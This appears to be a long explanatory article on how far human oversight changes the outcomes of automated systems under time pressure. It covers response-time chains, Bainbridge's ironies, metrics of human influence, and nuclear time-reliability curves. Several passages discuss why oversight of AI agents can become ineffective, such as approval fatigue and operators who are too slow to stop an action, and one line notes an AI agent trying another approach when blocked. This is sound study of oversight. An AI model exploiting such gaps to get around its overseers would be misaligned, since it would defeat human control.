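# How far human intervention still changes outcomes in automated systems under time pressure

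## What it means for a human intervention to change the outcome

Many automated systems have a person watching them. A driver sits behind the wheel of a self-steering car, pilots watch an autopilot, operators watch a reactor or a power grid, and software developers watch AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. These people are usually there to correct the machine's errors. Here, an intervention is any human act meant to change what an automated system is doing. It can be a correction, a takeover of the controls, a stop, or an override, in which the human's chosen action replaces the machine's. Psychologists and engineers have studied interventions for decades, at first mostly in aviation and the process industries. Lawmakers have since taken an interest too, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

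The person in attendance normally has the authority to intervene, but doing so may not change the result. Someone who holds the stop button for a process that finishes in a tenth of a second has full authority to stop it but cannot react in time to affect it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call the worst version of this an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. They judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they treat authority as only one of several preconditions, alongside skill, willingness, a correct picture of the situation and an intervention that is actually available. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists usable evidence, time to assess it, authority and a means of changing the outcome, and says that without these,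 approval is largely a formality. Both works are conceptual, and neither measures how often the conditions hold.

An intervention can also make the outcome worse, as when a person replaces a correct machine action with a worse one (a false override).

### The chain from noticing to taking effect

An intervention changes the outcome only if several steps all succeed. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and do it. Then the action has to take effect on the machine and on whatever the machine controls.

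Nuclear safety analysts have worked out the human part of this chain in particular detail. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus, 2020) describes a method that staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed to estimate how often operators will fail at a required action. The method divides the action into detection, understanding, decision-making and execution, and adds coordination where several teams take part. Each failure is conditional on the steps before it. A failure of understanding, for instance, means that the operators picked up the right cues but misread the situation. The chance of completing the action is therefore the product of the chances of success at each step. If each of four steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time, all four succeed about 81 per cent of the time.

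People lose time at every step of an intervention, for different reasons. They are slow to notice a problem when the cue comes late. NRC guidance from 2012 on fires in nuclear plants begins its timeline with the delay before the operators get any cue, and warns that the fire may disable the instruments that would have provided one. Understanding the problem is slow because a single reading rarely settles what is happening. People can also misunderstand the situation without feeling any delay, and if they think all is well, they have no reason to consider intervening. Slides from 2000 by SA Technologies, a human-factors consultancy, list the Airbus A320 that crashed at Strasbourg in 1992, whose crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees.

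Deciding takes little time when a written procedure ties one response to one set of readings, and Xing and colleagues let analysts neglect decision failures in that case. It takes longer when people have to compare options, ask for permission or wait until they are sure. Acting may take a second on a touchscreen. In a burning plant, it includes walking to the equipment, finding tools and putting on protective clothing, all of which the NRC tells analysts to count. After the person has acted, valves still need time to close and vehicles still need time to slow down.

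Xing and colleagues also distinguish two ways operators can fail. They may run out of time, with probability Pt, or they may have enough time and still make an error, with probability Pc. The overall probability of failure is 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt). If a crew has a 10 per cent chance of making an error and a 20 per cent chance of running out of time, its overall chance of failure is 28 per cent. A shortage of time raises Pt directly and also raises Pc by putting operators under pressure.

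### Five seconds on a road

The time budget is the time between the first moment a human could know that action is needed and the moment when action becomes useless. The response time is how long the human needs to notice, understand, decide and act. The time margin is the time budget minus the response time, and it is negative when the human is too late. The point of no return is the last moment when an intervention can still prevent the bad outcome entirely.

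Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) under automatic control. A stationary obstacle comes into view 150 m ahead, and the automation does not react. The time budget is 5 seconds, because by then the car has hit the obstacle. If the brakes can slow the car by 8 m/s every second, it needs 30² ÷ (2 × 8), or about 56 m, to stop. Braking must therefore start before the car has covered 94 m, which it does 3.1 seconds after the obstacle appears. That is the point of no return. (The sum leaves out steering and assumes that the brakes bite at once with full force, so a real driver has a little less time.)

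A driver who brakes after 1.5 seconds stops with almost 50 m to spare. If the driver brakes too late to stop in time, the impact speed in m/s is the square root of 30² − 2 × 8 × d, where d is the distance in metres left when braking starts.

| Braking starts after | Distance left | Impact speed | Share of kinetic energy left at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 s | 56 m | 0 | 0 |
| 3.5 s | 45 m | 13.4 m/s | 20% |
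| 4.0 s | 30 m | 20.5 m/s | 47% |
| 4.5 s | 15 m | 25.7 m/s | 73% |
| never | 0 m | 30 m/s | 100% |

The driver who brakes at 4 seconds has a positive time margin of one second but still crashes. A positive margin means only that the intervention still has some effect, and that effect shrinks the further past the point of no return it comes. The energy left at impact rises linearly with the delay, by about 5 per cent of the original energy for every tenth of a second. Impact speed rises fastest at the start, and a delay of a tenth of a second past the point of no return already produces a collision at about 7 m/s.

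If we count only prevented collisions, braking at 3.5 seconds scores the same as never braking, although it removes four fifths of the car's energy before impact. The NRC's fire guidance has a similar cut-off, with analysts setting the probability of failure to 1.0 when an action requires more time than is available. This is defensible for deciding whether an operator action can count towards preventing core damage, but even there the NRC asks for a range of crew times when the time required is close to the time available, because a small change in the estimate can make a feasible action infeasible. For cars and most other supervised systems, harm comes in degrees, so a measure of human influence should be continuous too.

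### Approving an action and stopping one

The driver in the example can only interrupt something that is already happening. Other people have to approve each action before the machine takes it. The proposed action does no damage while the machine waits, so a slow approval usually leads to expense or inconvenience. There are exceptions, such as a patient with a brain haemorrhage, who gets worse while the doctor considers the machine's reading of the scan. More often, the approver's attention tends to lapse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, who confirm one request after another until they no longer look closely at what they are approving. These users may have very little effect on the outcome even when they have plenty of time to decide.

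When a person can only stop the machine, doing nothing lets the action go ahead, and every second spent understanding it leaves less time to stop it. According to *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), people tend to avoid an emergency stop when the restart is slow and costly, and let the process run. The paper instead proposes a button that suspends the automation for a preset time, after which it resumes automatically. This seems sensible for something like a truck's brake assistant, but it is less useful for a process that has no safe resting state, such as an aircraft in flight.

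According to Mitchell and colleagues, the duty to prevent harm comes from aviation, and the duty to authorise actions comes from autonomous weapons. Users of AI agents now tend to have both duties while also trying to get their own work done.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who worked on process control, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation itself makes the human's response time worse. Her short paper is still the usual starting point for the subject. She argued that designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that includes the rare and difficult cases, but loses the easy, everyday work that used to keep them in practice.

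Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas a novice makes the output swing around the target. A formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may now control the plant like a novice, and cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction. Knowledge fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

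An operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge reported that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over from the automation at once has no such period and acts on minimal information. The takeover comes when something has gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual.

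Automation can also shorten the time a human has to intervene by delaying the point at which they could detect a fault. A good controller compensates for a developing fault, so the readings stay normal until the fault has grown beyond what the controller can handle. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

She recommended different safeguards depending on how fast a failure develops. If a process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, manual shutdown is usable. If failures develop somewhat faster, thoroughly drilled responses may gain time, provided that operators practise them often on a realistic simulator. For failures that unfold within a few seconds without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response instead of human intervention. If engineers could not supply an automatic response and the consequences of failure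 were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

*Ironies of Automation* is an argument supported by examples and other people's studies. It contains no estimate of how much slower or worse a deskilled operator is, and some of the studies it cites found that automation helped. In one, control in a complex cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot, although manual control was better when there was only a single loop to manage. In another, pilots reported planning further ahead in aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was flying, presumably because it freed them to think. Automation can reduce an operator's awareness of one thing while giving them time for another, so the net effect has to be measured case by case.

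### Out of the loop

People who only monitor an automated system are worse at taking over when it fails than people who have been controlling it. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. It arises partly from loss of skill and partly from loss of situation awareness (perceiving and understanding what matters in one's surroundings). SA Technologies divides the problem into detecting that the system has failed and understanding its state, which are the first two links of the chain.

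Telling people to pay attention does little. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950 for the claim that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for no more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect changes instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. The problem is more serious when a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, because the person monitoring it cannot check the decisions as they happen and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable.

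One response is to automate less than is possible. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, studied levels of automation between fully human and fully machine control in a simulated task, reasoning that operators who still do part of the work keep track of it better. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

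Mitchell and colleagues think the same decline is under way among people who supervise AI agents. They cite developers who are no longer familiar with the code they are supposed to review. Their position paper relies partly on self-reports and on studies of AI use in general, so the claim about agents is plausible but not settled.

### Time, uncertainty and stakes

Three variables recur in the evidence in the remaining sections. Time means how long the person has to intervene compared with how long they take to respond. Uncertainty covers whatever the person does not know about the situation, including whether anything is wrong. Stakes are the size of the loss if things go badly.

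The car example shows how time, uncertainty and stakes interact. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the same car needs 112.5 m to stop, and the point of no return comes 1.25 seconds after the obstacle appears instead of 3.1. A driver who cannot judge the grip does not know which deadline applies. The driver may also be unable to tell at 150 m whether the shape on the road is a stalled car or a plastic sheet. Looking for another second would help to settle that but leave a second less to act, while braking hard for a plastic sheet with a lorry close behind would be a false override with its own consequences. Speed changes both the stakes and the deadline. At 20 m/s, with the same five seconds of warning on a dry road, the driver has 3.75 seconds before the point of no return, and the worst possible impact is a third slower. An experimenter can vary time, uncertainty and stakes separately,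 but in crash records and incident reports they tend to get worse together, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused the human intervention to fail.

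## Measures of how much the human changes the result

To find out whether people lose influence as time runs short, researchers need to measure influence. Four candidate measures are the override rate, the intervention effect, the human information share and empowerment. They measure different things, so giving an operator a few more seconds can raise three of them even as the operator does more damage.

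### Override rate

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of machine actions that the person could have overridden. A loan officer who overturns 6 of 100 automated recommendations has an override rate of 6 per cent. It is the easiest of the four measures to calculate because it requires only a log of the decisions.

The override rate is also hard to interpret. A loan officer who overrides the machine six times may have caught six mistakes or spoiled six good decisions. If the rate is zero, the machine may have been right every time. The officer may also have stopped looking, like the users with approval fatigue whom Mitchell and colleagues describe, or may not have reached a view before the case closed. Logs can also overstate the human's effect, since many record that somebody pressed a button but not whether they pressed it in time to change the outcome.

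Ignoring an automated warning can look much worse in hindsight than it was. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) starts with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to a trader's unauthorised deals in 2011. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive and the co-heads of the equities division resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign in such a case. Anti-fraud systems flag many honest transactions, and intensive care monitors sound so many alarms needing no response that staff become less responsive to them. Someone who disregards one more alarm may be making the right decision, given how often such alarms are false.

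Compliance with an alerting system means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means not intervening when it is silent. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes the two as somewhat independent and affected by different factors. Separate override rates for alarms and for silence are therefore more informative than a single rate, but they still do not show whether the overrides improved outcomes.

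### Intervention effect

The intervention effect is the expected loss without the human's intervention minus the expected loss with it, in the same situations:

intervention effect = E[loss without intervention] − E[loss with intervention]

This measure is positive when the human helps and negative when they do harm. It is the only one of the four measures that uses the units of the loss itself, such as money or injuries. Late interventions, false overrides and high stakes all affect it.

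Suppose that a machine errs in 2 per cent of cases. An operator who responds in time catches 80 per cent of these errors, each catch saving, say, $100,000, but also wrongly overrides 5 per cent of the machine's correct actions. An operator who responds too late has no effect. Response times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 2.5 seconds and a sigma (the standard deviation of the logarithm of response time) of 0.5, so a few responses take much longer than the median.

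The gain per case is then

P(in time) × [0.02 × 0.80 × 100 − 0.98 × 0.05 × cost of a false override]

The first product in the brackets is the value of the catches, 1.60 per case. If the loss from a false override is 20, false overrides subtract 0.98 per case, so an operator who is always in time produces a net gain of 0.62. If the loss is 40, they subtract 1.96, and the result is a net loss of 0.36.

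| Time budget | Operator in time | Override rate | Effect per case, false override costs 20 | Effect per case, false override costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 33% | 2.1% | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| 3 s | 64% | 4.2% | 0.40 | −0.23 |
| 5 s | 92% | 6.0% | 0.57 | −0.33 |
| 7 s | 98% | 6.4% | 0.61 | −0.35 |

When the penalty for a false override is low, cutting the time budget from 7 seconds to 2 removes two thirds of the operator's benefit. When the penalty is high, the operator makes the result worse at every time budget, but does less harm at shorter ones because there are fewer chances to intervene. The override rate is the same in both cases. Only about a quarter of overrides are correct at any time budget, so whether the operator helps overall depends on the penalty for the rest. The operator breaks even when that penalty is about 33 per false override.

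The operator's effect also depends on how accurate the machine is. If the machine's error rate halves to 1 per cent while the operator stays exactly as good as before, the gain of 0.57 becomes a loss of 0.17, assuming a penalty of 20 for a false override and a time budget of five seconds. The operator now has fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct actions to spoil. An operator who improved results may therefore do net harm after the machine is upgraded, and measuring the operator's performance alone would not reveal this.

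The example assumes that accuracy does not depend on time. An operator who responds within two seconds is as likely to be right as one who takes six, so the time budget changes the size of the effect but not its sign. If the two-second budget also halved the share of errors that the operator catches, from 80 to 40 per cent, the gain of 0.20 would become a loss of 0.06. Laboratory studies have examined whether accuracy falls in this way. The example also treats an intervention as either in time or useless. For a car, where late braking still reduces the damage, the saving of 100 would have to shrink gradually with delay. Control-room analysts use time-reliability curves to estimate the chances of being in time.

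The main practical difficulty is that nobody observes both the loss with human intervention and the loss without it. When a driver brakes, the record contains only the trip with braking, so somebody has to reconstruct the trip without it or compare it with similar trips in which nobody braked. Test designs differ mainly in how they do this. Rare errors make the effect even harder to estimate. In the example with a three-second budget, most cases show no difference, a few show a gain of 100, and a few more show a loss of 20. Estimating the average effect of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.10 would take roughly 11,500 cases, even if the analyst knew what would have happened in each case without the operator.

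### Human information share

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses information theory to measure human influence without putting a value on any outcome. The model calculates how well the final action could be predicted from the machine's side alone and credits the human with whatever remains unpredictable. Douer and Meyer call the result the human's comparative responsibility, meaning causal contribution rather than blame. A more neutral name is the human information share.

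The model relies on entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of how unpredictable something is. If Z can take several values with probabilities p(z), its entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 95 per cent of the time has 0.29 bits, because one can nearly always guess the result, and a two-headed coin has none. The conditional entropy H(Z|Y) is the average unpredictability of Z for someone who already knows Y. The share is

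Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

where Z is the action that the whole system carries out and Y stands for the machine's variables. In the full model, these are the machine's measurements, its analysis and the action it selects. For a simple alarm, Y is just "alarm" or "no alarm". The share is 0 if the machine's variables determine the action completely and 1 if they tell us nothing about it.

Suppose a machine outputs "act" half the time and a human reverses 5 per cent of its choices at random. The final action is still "act" half the time, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the machine's output can predict the final action with 95 per cent confidence, which leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty, so the share is 0.29. If the human reverses only 1 per cent of the choices, the share is 0.08.

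These figures are the same whether the reversals are right or wrong, so the share measures influence rather than benefit. A human who ignores the machine and flips a coin has a share of 1, the highest possible value, but makes the system useless. The share also does not depend on the stakes. An operator who reverses one choice in a thousand has a share of about 0.01, whether the reversal prevents a meltdown or corrects a spelling mistake. In the worked example above, if the machine outputs "act" half the time and the overrides fall evenly on both answers, the share rises from 0.15 at two seconds to 0.34 at seven. It rises by the same amount when the penalty for a false override is 40, even though the extra time then makes the outcome worse.

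A human who reverses every choice the machine makes scores 0 on this measure, because anyone who knows what the machine said can predict the final choice. The human's share also depends on how varied the machine's choices are. If the machine says "act" only 1 per cent of the time, a human who reverses 1 per cent of its choices at random has a share of 0.58 instead of 0.08, because the machine's choices vary so little. One therefore cannot compare shares between a system that often says "act" and one that rarely does without looking at the base rates.

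The model also assumes that the system adds no noise of its own. In a real plant, a valve that sticks at random would add unpredictability, which the formula would count as human influence. Z is the action, such as whether a weapon fires, not what happens afterwards.

### What the model predicts

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a simplified autonomous weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. The human sees the machine's classification, has some independent information and always makes the final decision. Detection sensitivity describes how well the human and the machine can each tell targets from non-targets. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average readings for targets and non-targets. An observer with a sensitivity of 0 is guessing, while one with a sensitivity of 3 is rarely wrong.

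The human's share falls as the machine gets better and rises as the human gets better. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, the share drops below 20 per cent, and beyond three times it is close to zero. The share is around 40 to 60 per cent if the two are equally good, and 60 to 80 per cent if they are equally poor, since the human has little reason to rely on a poor machine. Douer and Meyer conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading, because a person with full authority over every decision may have almost no effect on them.

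That conclusion assumes a human who is perfectly rational and knows exactly how good the machine is. Such a person defers to a better judge, so the low share is a sign of good sense and does not mean the person is useless. Someone who checks every recommendation carefully, and agrees each time because the machine happens to be right, scores 0, and so does someone who is asleep. Only the person checking could notice if the machine failed.

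The model leaves out time, and the paper suggests that future work extend it to include the rate at which people can take in and pass on information. The paper also finds that a human who must approve each action and a human who can only stop it may have the same share, because the same diagram of information flow describes both. Since the model leaves out time, this result holds only if neither human is ever late.

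An operator who agrees with everything the machine proposes can still appear to control about half of the outcome, purely by being slow. At the three-second budget above, the operator is too slow in 36 per cent of cases. If the operator can only stop actions, this lateness changes nothing. Every proposed action goes ahead, and the share is 0. If the machine needs approval and unanswered proposals lapse, the lateness blocks 36 per cent of the proposed actions, and the share is 0.52 when the machine proposes to act half the time.

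The calculation also assumes stationarity, meaning that the human and the machine behave the same way throughout the period measured. Learning and fatigue violate this assumption. Douer and Meyer suggest computing the share repeatedly and checking whether it stabilizes. For systems under time pressure, one should at least compute it separately for each time budget, because one can learn very little about the ten worst seconds from an average over a year of routine operation.

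### Two experiments with rectangles

Douer and Meyer tested the model on students at Tel Aviv University, who acted as quality inspectors. Participants saw a rectangle on a screen and had to accept it as intact or reject it as defective. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths of defective and intact items overlapped. A red or green light showed the machine's classification. Forty per cent of the items were defective. Participants gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

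In the first experiment, 60 participants each worked with a poor machine and a good one, for 100 trials with each. The first 50 trials with each machine were for learning. The experimenters controlled the participants' own ability by changing how far the lengths overlapped, so that the task allowed a sensitivity of 1 for half of the participants and 2.3 for the other half.

The second experiment had 30 participants, all with a sensitivity of 1, and two machines that were both good, and equally so, at telling defective items from intact ones. The machines differed only in their decision threshold, the strength of evidence at which they turned the light red. One used the threshold that suited the participants' payoffs. The other used a much lower threshold to avoid missing defects. It caught 99.6 per cent of the defective items but also flagged 65 per cent of the intact ones, so a red light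 was right only about half the time. The model predicted that participants would have a share of 12 per cent with the first machine and 73 per cent with the second.

| Participant's sensitivity | Machine's sensitivity | Predicted share | Measured share | Joint sensitivity achieved (best possible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 1.1 (1.3) |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.0 (2.3) |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 2.1 (2.3) |
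| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 2.6 (3.0) |
| 1.0 | 2.3, matching threshold (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 2.0 (2.3) |
| 1.0 | 2.3, anxious threshold (second experiment) | 73% | 85% | 1.0 (1.4) |

The model ranked the conditions in nearly the right order. Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and measured shares, but this is a correlation across six averages and does not show that the levels agree. Where the model predicted a share of 12 per cent, the participants' measured shares were 46 and 43 per cent.

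The weaker participants with the good machine would have sorted the items better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. With the machine, they reached a sensitivity of 2.0, while the machine alone had 2.3. Douer and Meyer attribute this to overconfidence. In the questionnaires, though, the weaker participants in the first experiment rated their own ability lower than the stronger ones did, and both groups recognised which machine was better. The weaker participants therefore seem to have had a rough idea of their own ability and still not followed the machine enough.

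The weaker participants had worse results when they had more influence. In the second experiment, their human information share was twice as high with the anxious machine as with the matching one, but their joint sensitivity was half as high. With the anxious machine, they did about as well as a perfect observer could have done using only the rectangles. A regulator could therefore raise the human information share by giving people a badly tuned machine, even if results got worse.

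The alarm-prone machine also shows why it helps to separate compliance (how people respond to an alarm) from reliance (how they respond when there is none). Participants' mistake was almost entirely in reliance. When the light was red, they used nearly the best possible cut-off for the rectangle's length. When it was green, and therefore right 99 per cent of the time, they should have accepted almost anything, but they kept rejecting items that looked long.

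Each rectangle stayed on the screen for 30 seconds, and participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. The experiments therefore did not test people who are rushed or who must wait months to learn whether an override was correct. The results suggest that people can keep more influence than they should even when they have enough time, a problem that more time would not fix.

### A single past event

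An investigator usually wants to know about one accident, but nobody can calculate entropy from a single case. Douer and Meyer therefore propose two further measures for single cases, which apply when a human chose the final action. If the machine acted entirely alone, as when a car brakes without the driver, Douer and Meyer set the human's contribution at zero.

One measure covers the information behind the decision. The investigator works out three sets of probabilities for the state of the world: x_S, what a rational person would have believed from the machine's information alone, x_H, what that person would have believed from their own observations alone, and x, the belief that combines both. The human's share of the information is

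D(x, x_S) / [D(x, x_S) + D(x, x_H)]

where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap at all. If the combined belief is the same as the one the machine would have produced alone, the human contributed nothing.

The other measure covers the choice itself. It compares the expected utility U of the chosen action with that of the best available action, given everything the human knew at the time:

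reasonableness = e^U(chosen) / e^U(best)

The best action scores 1, and clearly worse actions score close to 0. Stakes enter here and not in the information share.

In one example, 20 per cent of items are signals, which should be accepted. The machine reports that an item is a signal, which puts the probability at 72 per cent. The human has seen strong evidence against a signal, which without the machine's report would put the probability at 1 per cent. Together the two sources give 8 per cent. On this measure, the human supplied 79 per cent of the information, despite being a somewhat weaker detector than the machine, because this observation was so clear. The human rejects the item, but it was a signal, and the error loses 20 points. The decision still scores 1 for reasonableness, because rejecting had an expected value of 7.6 points, against −8.4 for accepting.

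Investigators of the UBS losses could use this kind of reasoning if they knew how often the bank's warnings were false and what the staff could see for themselves. However, the reasonableness score is flawed because it depends on the units used for payoffs. If the same payoffs are recorded in units a hundred times larger, the gap of 16 points becomes 0.16, and accepting the item scores 0.85 instead of almost 0. Until investigators agree on a scale, the score can identify the best action but cannot show how bad the others were. The information share describes what an ideal reasoner would have done with the evidence, but the real operator may have weighed it quite differently. Time is missing here too, because Douer and Meyer take the information available at the moment of decision as given and do not examine whether the operator had long enough to absorb it.

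### Empowerment

Empowerment concerns what people could have done, whereas the information share is calculated from what they did. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, treat an agent's actions as messages that pass through the environment and arrive at its own sensors, and call the most information it could transmit in this way its empowerment. They developed it to explain how organisms and robots might find useful behaviour without a specific goal. They measure it only from what the agent's body makes possible, regardless of how the agent actually behaves.

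In the notation of *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, the version for n steps is

E = max over p(a) of I(S_t+n ; A_t^n)

A_t^n is a sequence of n actions starting at time t, and S_t+n is the sensor reading n steps later. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the reading. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions of the action sequences. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity and use it to measure how much data a telephone line can carry. According to *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, the distribution that reaches the maximum differs from how an agent guided by empowerment would act.

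If each action has a definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. A working stop button gives the operator 1 bit, because the process either stops or continues. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) states that empowerment is zero when every action leads to the same next state. An operator whose time budget has run out is in this position. The careful supervisor who always agrees with the machine had an information share of 0, but keeps 1 bit of empowerment as long as the button works.

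Empowerment does not reflect how much the difference a human makes is worth. Suppose the driver in the five-second example can either brake fully or do nothing, and the sensor reads the speed at impact. The driver has 1 bit of empowerment whether braking would start after 3.5 seconds or after 4.5, because either would change the impact speed, although braking at 4.5 seconds has much less benefit. Empowerment stays at 1 bit until the last instant and then drops to 0.

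The standard definition also leaves out response time, since it counts all available actions, including those a human could not choose quickly enough. It can be adapted to include delay by treating the human's need to stop the machine as the input and lateness as noise in the channel. In the worked example, the operator succeeds in 33, 64, 92 and 98 per cent of cases when given 2, 3, 5 and 7 seconds, which gives 0.20, 0.45, 0.79 and 0.93 bits. This version falls as time runs short, but like the override rate and the information share, it is the same whether the penalty for a false override is 20 or 40.

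The choice of the horizon n also matters because, as Klyubin and colleagues point out, the measure detects only what the actions can reach within it. If a valve takes a minute to close and the horizon is ten seconds, the person who can close it appears powerless. Their version is also open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, whereas a real operator watches what happens and adjusts.

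*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a closed-loop version of empowerment for a human interacting with a robot, in which each action may depend on everything that has happened so far. Over T steps with a choice of k actions at each, this empowerment cannot exceed T × log₂ k bits. The paper also proves that a person can have very high empowerment over things that matter to no human goal. A passenger who can set the cabin lights to any of 256 colours has 8 bits of empowerment, while a passenger with only an emergency stop has 1, so a designer who maximised empowerment would choose the lights. Swapping the wires of the stop and go buttons would not change the passenger's empowerment, although a person who didn't know about the swap would get the opposite of what they wanted.

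An analyst can partly fix this by counting only the results that matter. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" to select which parts of the future state go into the calculation, so an analyst could include the car's speed and leave out the cabin lights. Choosing the sensor also helps with a limitation of the original definition, which counts only the influence that agents can perceive themselves. A remote operator whose video feed has frozen may still be able to stop the vehicle, but would score zero if the analyst counted only what appears on the operator's screen.

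Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure of goal attainment that Heitzig developed with another colleague. For each goal that a person might have, it takes the probability C that the person would reach the goal if they tried, and combines these as

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the exponent ζ is at least 1, and a larger value gives more weight to goals that the person can reach reliably. For the goal of stopping a machine, C would simply be the chance of succeeding in time. This seems closer to what oversight requires, although somebody has to draw up the list of goals, and the basic form treats them all alike. In simulations of random one-step environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that empowerment and goal attainment were correlated, along with a third quantity, how much an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching. Yet the three scores agreed on which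 situation was best only about as often as a coin flip. They do not claim that any of them is a safe objective for an AI system.

All of these calculations need a model of what would follow from every available action, including actions nobody has ever taken. The standard algorithm was too slow to run on a working robot in 2015, when *Efficient Empowerment* proposed a faster approximation. A supervised machine adds another problem because it also acts and may react to the human. According to *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, the single-agent definition does not extend directly to several interacting agents. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues get around this by holding the robot's policy fixed and averaging over its actions. This is reasonable for an autopilot with known rules, but less so for an AI agent that tries another approach when somebody blocks its first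 one.

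## Control-room studies: the chance of acting in time

Since the early 1980s, nuclear safety analysts have been estimating the chance that operators act too late. They need the figure for risk assessments, in which they calculate how likely a series of failures is to damage the reactor core. These failures can be mechanical, such as a pump that does not start, or human, such as a crew that takes forty minutes to restore cooling when it had thirty. Analysts call the study of human failures "human reliability analysis".

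Control-room studies analyze lateness mainly with the time-reliability curve, which gives the probability that operators have not yet responded correctly after a given time. The curve provides the chance of responding in time, which is one part of the intervention effect, but it does not measure how much loss a timely response avoids.

### The handbook's diagnosis curve

The classic curve comes from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), first issued as a draft for the NRC. It gives the probability that operators fail to diagnose what has gone wrong in the time available. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Simulation and Non-Simulation Based Human Reliability Analysis Approaches* (2014), this probability is 1 right after the event, then falls along a lognormal curve and approaches zero as the available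 time grows. If a second abnormal event occurs, the analyst adds ten minutes to the time for diagnosing it, so a crew with twenty minutes is as likely to diagnose the second event as a crew with ten minutes is to diagnose a single one.

The curve is based entirely on expert consensus. Idaho National Laboratory calls the timing estimates "highly speculative" and reports that no data supported them. The curve also does not account for operators' expertise, so it gives a veteran crew and a new one the same probability.

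Operators who have settled on the wrong explanation may stay with it for hours, and the extra time does not help them unless something makes them look again. The curve also fails to account for this, because it implies that anyone with enough time will eventually succeed.

The NRC also sponsored early work on how long operators take to act. A draft American standard, ANSI-N660, set time criteria for operator actions, and a preliminary assessment examined the need for data to guide those criteria and proposed field records and simulator tests. Later, a computer recorded the response times of 24 groups of operators from three utilities during a set of ten exercises in a boiling water reactor's control-room simulator. The NRC reported that these times generally fell within the draft standard's limits. This supports the limits, although operators in a simulator exercise know that something is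 about to happen.

### Measuring time in multiples of the crew's median

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the American electricity industry, developed the Human Cognitive Reliability (HCR) model. It covers all the actions operators have to take, whereas the handbook's curve covers only diagnosis. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the HCR model's curves are also based on data, which came from EPRI's Operator Reliability Experiments in the 1980s.

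The analyst first estimates how long the crew needs to recognise the problem, diagnose it and carry out the recovery, adjusting each estimate for experience, stress and the quality of the displays and controls. The analyst then compares the total with the time available and uses a curve to find the probability that the crew will not respond in time.

Analysts measure the time available in multiples of the crew's median response time. If a crew typically takes 20 minutes and has 30, its scaled time is 1.5. A crew that typically takes 4 minutes and has 6 also has a scaled time of 1.5 and gets the same probability from the same curve. Analysts can therefore use a few curves for hundreds of actions.

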